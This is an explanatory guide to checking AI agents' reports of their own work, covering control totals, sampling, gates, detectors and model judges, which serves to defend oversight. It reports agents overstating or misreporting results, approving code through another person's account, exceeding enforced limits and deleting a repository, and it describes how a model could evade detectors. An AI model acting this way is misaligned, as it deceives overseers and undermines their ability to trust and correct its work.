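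A hash total is the sum of a field such as the account number, even though the sum itself may mean nothing. ACT Wiki's *Hash total*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, notes that it can detect omissions and duplicates. Suppose the accounts department numbers its invoices from 1 to 120 as they arrive, so the numbers add up to 7,260. If the agent skips invoice 31 and enters invoice 17 twice, the table still has 120 rows, but the numbers add up to 7,246. Errors can cancel out, though. Skipping invoices 20 and 30 and entering 24 and 26 twice leaves both the count and the sum unchanged.

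A control total is useful only if it doesn't come from the agent. Counting the files in the folder takes almost no time, but a total of the invoice amounts is quick to get only if the company already has one, for example because a clerk entered the amounts in a ledger when the invoices arrived.

### What a spot check can find

Many reviewers would pick a few invoices and look them up in the table. If a reviewer draws ten of the 120 at random, the chance that the first is one the agent processed is 114 in 120. If it is, the chance for the second is 113 in 119, and so on. The chance that the sample misses all six skipped invoices is therefore:

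114/120 × 113/119 × … × 105/111 ≈ 0.59

The reviewer finds nothing wrong about 59% of the time. With 20 invoices, this still happens 33% of the time, and the reviewer would need to draw 47 to bring it below 5%. Counting the rows takes less work and finds the gap every time.

Drawing the sample from the table is worse, because all 114 rows are invoices that the agent processed. The reviewer could check every row and never find a skipped invoice. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors of US public companies, warns in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that sampling recorded items can't expose omitted ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can start from the shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

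Spot checks are better for finding misread amounts, which a count can't detect. If 30 of the 120 invoices had a wrong amount, ten random draws would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. If six did, the draws would miss them all 59% of the time, just as with the skipped invoices. Finding no errors in ten invoices is therefore good evidence against a widespread fault but weak evidence against a rare one. The draw also has to be random, because the first ten files in the folder might all be clean PDFs, with the scans at the end.

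The PCAOB standard tells auditors to examine an item individually if an error in it could be too large to risk missing. A reviewer could open the five largest invoices and sample the rest. The standard also requires auditors to use the errors in a sample to estimate the errors in everything they sampled from. If two of ten randomly drawn invoices have wrong amounts, the best estimate for the folder is 24 wrong invoices, and correcting only those two would leave most of the errors in place.

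### Recomputing figures

Adding up the amounts in the agent's table takes seconds and gives £478,900, not the £482,300 in the report. The size of the gap can help explain the error. Swapping two digits in a number always changes it by a multiple of nine. The gap here is £3,400, which is not a multiple of nine, so a single swap can't account for it.

Adding up the column shows only that the report agrees with the table. If the agent misread £1,530 as £1,350 but added correctly, the report and the table would match and both would be wrong. Only a total from the source of record, or the invoice itself, would expose the mistake.

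A person can also check the figures in a table against each other. The IBM manual calls this crossfooting and illustrates it with a payroll, in which net pay and the four kinds of deduction have to add up to total earnings of $2,405.79. In the invoice example, the 9 flagged and 105 unflagged invoices add up to 114, which also shows that the report's figure of 120 is wrong.

A person can also compare every figure that appears in more than one place, such as the report, the working file and last week's version. In one case from Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that the scores on two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round of development, but the agent's own records had scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The report also left out four tasks on which the agent's final version had got worse. Comparing the report with the score file could have revealed both faults.

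This comparison misses a figure that is wrong everywhere it appears, and it is slow when a report has dozens of numbers. A person short of time can start with the figures that somebody will act on.

### Looking up the rule

Whenever a report mentions a standard, a policy or a threshold, the reviewer can ask where it comes from, open that document and search for it. In the invoice policy, searches for "tolerance" and "5%" find nothing, but a search for "mismatch" finds the £50 limit. Trying several words helps, because a real rule may be worded differently from the report. This takes a few minutes per rule.

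An agent's answer only tells the reviewer where to look in the document. The reviewer still has to find the passage, because even a precise reference to "section 4.2" may be invented. Andon Labs' vending agent, for example, supplied names for a pricing team that did not exist.

The search can't catch a rule that the agent applied without mentioning it. If the report had said only "nine invoices need attention", there would have been no "5%" to look up, and the reviewer would have had to apply the policy to the invoices. If the table lists both the invoice amount and the order amount, a spreadsheet filter for differences above £50 does this in a minute or two. If nobody has written the rule down, the reviewer has to ask the person who made the request.

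IBM's manual also covers calculation inputs that change from time to time, such as discounts and credit limits. It requires a signature for every change and a printed register of old and new values, which goes back to the responsible department for approval. A tolerance is the same kind of input. If a company keeps its current thresholds in one approved list, a reviewer can quickly see that 5% isn't on it.

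### Looking at the work itself

A reviewer can check an agent's claims about the state of a system by looking at the system. For a code change, this means opening the list of changed files, the pull request or the running version. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give examples of claims that the logs did not support. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. Checking the newest commit there would show whether the changes had arrived.

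A reviewer can check whether code was tested in its final form by comparing the time of the last edit with the time of the last test. In Wang and colleagues' study, the records contradicted six reports on newly created agents, and four of those reports described code as working when it had never run in its final form. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its finished program produced the required reports, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. For a live service, a reviewer can compare the version that is running with the version that contains the fix.

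Trying the result can reveal faults that inspecting it misses. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tried to repair a program that reported missing database tables. It added commands to create them and assured the user that the tables would now exist in time. The changed files looked right, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The agent's routine was discarding every command because each one began with a comment.

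Office work leaves similar evidence. In a test from *OfficePrism* (2026), an agent had to look up when three employees' contracts expired and open a ticket naming only those whose contracts ended before a certain date. The agent found all three dates and created a ticket, but it failed because of a reasoning error that was not apparent from its fluent, confident answer. The test caught the failure because it scores the database as well as the answer. A manager could catch the error by comparing the three dates with the names on the ticket.

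This check usually takes a few minutes if the reviewer has access to the system and knows where to look. It covers only the conditions the reviewer tries, so a page that loads during the check may still fail for another user.

### Asking what the agent skipped, assumed and did not verify

A person can ask the agent to end its report with three lists of what it skipped, what it assumed and what it did not verify, writing "none" for any list that is empty. For the invoices, the lists should name the six scans, the 5% tolerance and any amounts the agent was unsure of. This adds a sentence or two to the request and a minute of reading.

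A reviewer can also use a list of skipped items to decide what to do next. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors who can't examine a sampled item, for example because a document is missing, consider whether their conclusion would change if that item were wrong. If it would, they look for other evidence. Six unreadable scans might not matter much if they were for office supplies, but they probably would if they were for building work.

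The agent writes these lists itself, so they can be wrong. Smyth and colleagues asked every agent to report how it had scoped its review. In the 774 incomplete runs, agents admitted the gap only 152 times (about 20%), didn't mention it 213 times, and explicitly claimed to have covered everything 409 times. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 10%, but didn't mention the gap in another 66%.

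The study had no comparison runs without the question, so these figures don't show that asking is useless. Asking for file names might also work better than asking the agent to describe the scope. But an agent that skipped six invoices may well answer "none", so the reviewer still needs to count the invoices. That answer at least gives the reviewer an explicit false claim that the count can disprove.

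### Four acceptance questions and a model report

Yang and colleagues turned their four categories of unfaithful claims into questions for deciding whether to accept an agent's work. The last column applies the questions to the invoice report.

| What the report contains | Question | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim of success | Which required outcomes and conditions has the agent established? | Did it reconcile every invoice in the folder under the company's own rule? |
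| An action, number or check result | What does the record show? | What do the amounts in the table add up to? |
| Evidence for a claim | Does it belong to the named source, object and version? | Are these this month's invoices and the current orders? |
| A rule or an explanation of a cause | What supports it? | Which passage of the policy sets a 5% tolerance? |

They also say a report that something is complete or works should name the file or version it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains unchecked. For the plugin that hung in OpenCode, a faithful report would have given the 19-millisecond test result, mentioned that the test used a stand-in program, and added that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked."

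A faithful version of the invoice report might read: "The table covers 114 of the 120 invoices in the folder. I could not read the six scans listed below. The amount column for the 114 invoices adds up to £478,900. I had no policy document, so I flagged differences above 5%, which gave nine invoices. Is 5% the right threshold?"

A report can also be too cautious. Yang and colleagues point out that if the agent with the seven tooltips had withdrawn its whole claim, it would have removed the error but also hidden real progress. A good correction keeps the claim for the places the agent did update and names the one it missed.

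### Which checks researchers have tested

Yang and colleagues call their advice on reports design proposals and note that its effect on readers' decisions has yet to be tested. Al Hasan and Biswas propose tools that link an agent's claims to its commands, its file changes and the state of the system, but they did not build or test one.

There is a little direct evidence that counting helps. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an old mistake, in which an agent adds a skill (a file of instructions for agents) without updating the totals elsewhere in the documentation. In all three runs without a check, the agent left one or two totals out of date. In three other runs, a program counted the skills, blocked the agent from saving and printed the true number. The agent then corrected every total in two of these runs and declined the task in the third. The test was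 tiny, and a program rather than a person did the counting, but it suggests that agents can fix this kind of error once they have the right number.

People have used control totals for decades, but the manuals that recommend them give procedures, not measured results. *Counting the Bandages* tested looking figures up at their source, but with an AI reviewer. None of these studies compared people who used a checklist with people who read the report in their usual way, so it is unknown how much a checklist helps a human reviewer.

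### Whether checking uses up the time saved

People delegate work to save time, and checking takes time. Mittal and colleagues open their study with a Reddit user who watched most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that reducing supervision moves the work of verification rather than removing it. Somebody still has to set limits beforehand, then validate the result and repair any damage afterwards.

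*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) offers a formula for the trade-off. The expected cost of delegating a task is:

*C*ₐ + *C*ᵥ + (1 − *p*) × *φ* × *C*w

Delegating a task to an AI saves effort if *C*ₐ + *C*ᵥ + (1 − *p*)*φC*w is less than *C*w. Here *C*ₐ is the effort of using the AI, *C*ᵥ the effort of checking its work, *C*w the effort of doing the task by hand, *p* the chance that the AI's work is correct, and *φ* the share of errors the checks catch. The sum includes the third term because a worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

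Suppose the invoices would take six hours by hand, the request takes 20 minutes and the checks take 15. If the agent's work has a 40% chance of containing an error and the checks catch three-quarters of errors, the expected time spent redoing the work is 0.4 × 0.75 × 360, or 108 minutes. The total is 143 minutes, well below six hours. In practice it would be lower, because the manager would only need to open six scans and filter the table again. But if the reviewer reopens every invoice, checking alone takes six hours and the agent saves no time. For a ten-minute task, the 15 minutes of checks would take longer than the work itself.

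The formula has no term for errors that nobody finds, so it can make skipping the checks look better than it is. The paper's model also predicts that a slight improvement in the AI can abruptly move workers from checking its work to not checking at all, because they weigh effort against benefit.

How thoroughly to check should therefore depend on what someone will do with the result. Yang and colleagues recommend routine checks, with deeper ones for claims that affect what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests focusing on changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty and actions that affect other people. The PCAOB standard similarly allows auditors to accept some uncertainty when examining everything would cost too much relative to the harm a wrong conclusion could do.

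If the manager needs only a rough idea of the month's spending, an error of 0.7% in the total hardly matters, and checking the count and the sum is enough. If the payment system will pay every unflagged invoice that evening, the manager should also reapply the £50 rule and open the largest invoices before then.

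## Automatic checks and how well they work

A program can count invoices as well as a person can, and will do it on every run. Companies can automate checks with gates, which run fixed code when the agent takes a certain action, with a detector that compares the claims in a finished report with the trajectory (the record of what the agent did), or with a second model that reviews the work.

### Gates that run when the agent acts

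Claude Code, Cursor and several other harnesses let a company attach its own programs, called hooks, to fixed points in the agent's cycle. *YUL* (2026), a paper on security for coding agents, explains that a hook that runs before a tool call can allow or block the call. If the hook blocks it, the model receives the hook's message instead of the tool's result and can try again with a corrected call. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the harness waits for the hook's decision before it runs the tool, so the model can't skip the check by ignoring an instruction.

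In the invoice example, a hook could compare the number of files with the number of table rows whenever the agent tries to save its report, then block the save and return a message that six invoices are missing. It could also add up the amounts and reject the wrong total. It could reject the 5% tolerance only if the company kept a list of approved thresholds. An agent could still get past the count by adding six rows with made-up amounts, which only checking the scans would reveal.

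Real gates tend to check similarly simple facts. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) blocks an agent from editing a file it hasn't read in the current session. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a gate that identifies the files and program parts a command relies on and checks that they exist before the command runs. For *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), researchers used AI agents to run experiments and draft analyses, and a gate compared every number in the paper with the log files. Their checks also caught a draft that an agent had silently shortened.

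### When the agent runs the check itself

A written instruction to run a check is weaker than a hook. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) analysed their own use of a Claude Code workflow. After each block of tasks, a lead agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory, and it had to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those 11. It also passed some other undeclared changes as clean. Most of the 11 came from Abdo and Brom's own requests during the work or from the computer's environment, so carrying on may often have been harmless, but the agent was deciding for itself when the rule applied.

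Abdo and Brom also cite a study of agents working in loops with a maximum number of rounds. When the limit appeared only in the prompt, the loops exceeded it, and one ran for 67 rounds when the limit was 30. Even an enforced rule can fail if the agent has someone else's credentials. At a startup they mention, 71 of 263 code changes passed a required review only because an agent had approved them through the tech lead's account.

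### What gates catch and what they block

An automatic check can accept faulty work or reject sound work. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends reporting both error rates, because a check that rejects everything never accepts faulty work but is useless.

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) tested ways of deciding when an agent has finished, using 900 code repair runs. When the agent alone decided, 265 runs ended in false completions. Adding a gate cut that to 17 and raised sound completions from about 633 to 700. The share of accepted work that was wrong fell from 29.5% to 2.4%, although the first figure is imprecise (95% interval 15% to 45%). A stricter check, tested with the model Qwen-14B, allowed no false completions but accepted only 38.4% of runs and lost 311 sound ones.

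The gain was smaller for *Coati* (2026), a system that operates phone apps and audits each claim of completion. Without the audit, nine of 112 claimed completions were false (8.0%); with it, 16 of 299 were (5.4%). This difference could be due to chance. More convincingly, after the audit rejected 61 claims, the agent solved 40 of those tasks and reported the other 21 as failures.

An audit can also miss an error because it checks the wrong evidence. When a user asked an earlier version of the system to hide every sold listing, the agent hid one of six and reported that it was finished. The audit accepted this because it covered only the final screen, and the other five listings were further down. In another trial, two of 116 audits timed out and the system reported the tasks as done. It now labels such results as unverified. Any company that requires an automatic check has to decide what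 should happen when the check itself fails to run properly.

### Comparing a report with the trajectory

A gate needs someone to specify the facts beforehand, but an agent can claim almost anything in a report. Yang and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to build FaithDetector. It reads the complete report and the trajectory before it, picks out the claims that can be checked, and compares each one with the records. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, giving the evidence and a reason. It uses the categories from their audit of reports to decide what to look for, such as a test result from the wrong version. Its input doesn't include any later complaints from the user.

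The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports they had labelled themselves. As a baseline, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and trajectories and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags. F1 combines the two into one score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. For unfaithful claims alone, FaithDetector had 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall, compared with 78.75% and 59.71% for the baseline. The table converts these percentages into counts.

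| For every 100 unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87 | 60 |
| Missed | 13 | 40 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 9 | 16 |

In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that installing a project's software libraries had generated a file, because the agent had never looked for the file.

False alarms would make up a larger share of the flags if agents misreported less often. About one in five of the tested claims was unfaithful, and FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the faithful ones. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 claims of which only 20 were unfaithful, it would flag 17 of the unfaithful claims and about 22 of the 980 faithful ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

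### Whether the detector and its test share errors

The test is partly circular because the same team defined the categories, labelled the test claims and built the detector around those categories. If the annotators and FaithDetector misread a kind of evidence in the same way, the test counts the error as a correct answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They kept the test reports separate from those used in development, so the detector was not fitted to the test answers.

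The comparison with the plain request has another weakness. That request didn't explain that an unsupported claim counts as unfaithful even if it may be true, so some of the gap could come from different definitions. A second team could test for both problems by labelling new reports without using the categories.

Nobody has tested whether FaithDetector changes what people decide. Reviewers might use its flags to find the claims that most need checking, but they might also stop checking unflagged claims, including the 13 in 100 that FaithDetector misses.

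A detector that starts from the report's claims can also miss an omission if none of the claims relate to it. The method in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) separately checks all the recorded tool calls for missing actions, but it has to know which actions the task required. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) similarly concludes that omissions can be detected only by comparison with a list fixed in advance. For the invoices, this could be a list of the 120 file names, saved before the agent starts.

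Some gaps can be found in an agent's trajectory without judging whether its claims are true. *Soei* (2026) examined 322 to-dos that agents had marked as completed after editing files. In 57.8% of cases, the agent had run no check between making the edit and marking the to-do as completed. Much of that work may have been correct, but the completed status alone was not evidence that it was.

### Judges misled by confident wording

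A simpler approach is to show a model the whole trajectory and ask whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on customer service conversations in which the database showed the true outcome. Their scores are AUROC values, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.64 with any of the five sets of instructions. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better when it also received the exact requirements of the task (0.632).

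Confident closing language misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the five judges rated conversations 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. The judges did no better on tasks where agents wrote no closing message. On those tasks, they seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of completion, even if none of the actions had changed anything. All five judges are older models, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

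Advani got better results with a much simpler program, trained to recognise word patterns that accompany false success. Reviewing the 10% of conversations ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes with the program's ranking and 13% with the best judge's. Half of the program's flags would be false alarms. The program also depends on the wording it was trained on, and its AUROC fell from about 0.83 to below 0.7 when it was moved between airline and shop conversations. In a small test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the program and the judges in 20–25% of cases.

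### Second models that review the work

Newer models still have trouble judging finished code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models to accept or reject code that agents had submitted as complete. Half of the code was wrong, and the models judged it correctly 53% of the time. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

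Even so, a second model can improve the final result. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding models with and without 17 kinds of check on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, both graded automatically. The table shows the change in the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven models. Each range covers several versions of the check.

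| Type of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Sending the agent back when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a second model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The second model began in a fresh context with the task and the agent's changes. It could run its own checks but not alter the work. The agent then made the corrections. This added 13–25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench. Rejecting the agent's claim that it had finished and telling it to continue added 48–76%.

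Telling an agent to check its own work can also cause it to fail. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that deployed the website, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Cuadron and Gupta counted correct verdicts, while Zhang and colleagues graded the work after the agent had responded to the review. An unreliable reviewer can still improve the work if some of its objections are right and the wrong ones do little damage.

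### How agents respond to a rejection

Cuadron and Gupta measured that damage in another experiment. They gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each starting from the code the agent had left after the previous one. Without any feedback, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. They completed 59% when they received a message after each failed request saying that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work. The messages were based on hidden tests, and few companies have a check that good.

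The researchers then rejected some correct work at random, and about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the work intact. Rejecting one correct result in ten lowered completion by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half removed most of the benefit. Repairs after genuine failures also increased the share of chains in which something that had worked stopped working, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

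Telling an agent what failed helps more than just rejecting its work. For two of the models, one message naming the failed tests helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%. These results favour a gate that lists the six missing invoices over one that only returns the work for another look.

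False alarms probably do more harm when a person has to deal with them. If only one in eight of a gate's warnings is correct, as at the calligraphy firm, people may start to dismiss them without reading them.

### Whether the reviewer should be a different model

A model that reviews its own work might miss the same things twice or favour its own style. *AgentLens* (2026) had two models judge two coding agents, one from each judge's family. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each preferred the agent from the other judge's family. Half of that imbalance came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with, which are weak evidence of whether the judges would overlook a missing file. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) surveys research on such favouritism and describes it as real but small, uneven and mostly about style.

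*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested error detection on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. One review by the same Claude model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because the program that matched findings to errors searched for Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in one of the runs compared were in English.

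The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives no clear reason to avoid a reviewer from the same model family as the agent. A Qwen model reviewed every agent's work, and the two Qwen agents improved more than the others on Terminal-Bench, but not on SWE-bench.

The evidence a reviewing model can see may matter more than who built the model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among several models that read the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks against independent sources approved 22.9%. A second model that reads only the invoice agent's table can't find the six missing scans.

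### Checking during the task

Errors are easier to contain if a check runs before the agent builds on them. In the chains of coding requests, a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than usual.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends automated monitors that follow an agent as it works and stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, whether its actions can be undone, and what its design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. The paper counts payments, deletions and sent messages among irreversible actions. By this reasoning, a company should check the invoice table before its payment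 system acts on it, but can check a draft summary later.

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss serious failures. It bases this argument on experience in safety-critical industries, not on a trial with office agents.

### Training a model against a detector

Developers could also use a detector in training, penalising a model for every claim the detector flags. Yang and colleagues warn that the model might learn to evade the detector instead of reporting accurately. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. If a model learned to evade FaithDetector, the detector's measured recall of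 87% would no longer apply to it.

Penalties for false claims can also reward vagueness. Suppose training only deducts one point for each false claim. The original invoice report, with three false sentences, scores −3. An accurate report that names the six unread scans scores 0, but so does "The reconciliation table is attached." The agent gains nothing by mentioning the scans, and every extra claim is another chance to lose a point.

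To test for this problem, Yang and colleagues propose having an evaluator score three reports on the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one so hedged that it hides real progress. All three should get the same score for the task, and a separate score for reporting should distinguish them. To discourage silent omissions, the reporting score would also have to reward the agent for naming what it left out, which again requires a list of what the task included. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether training with such feedback makes reports more accurate, or whether it makes agents worse at the work.
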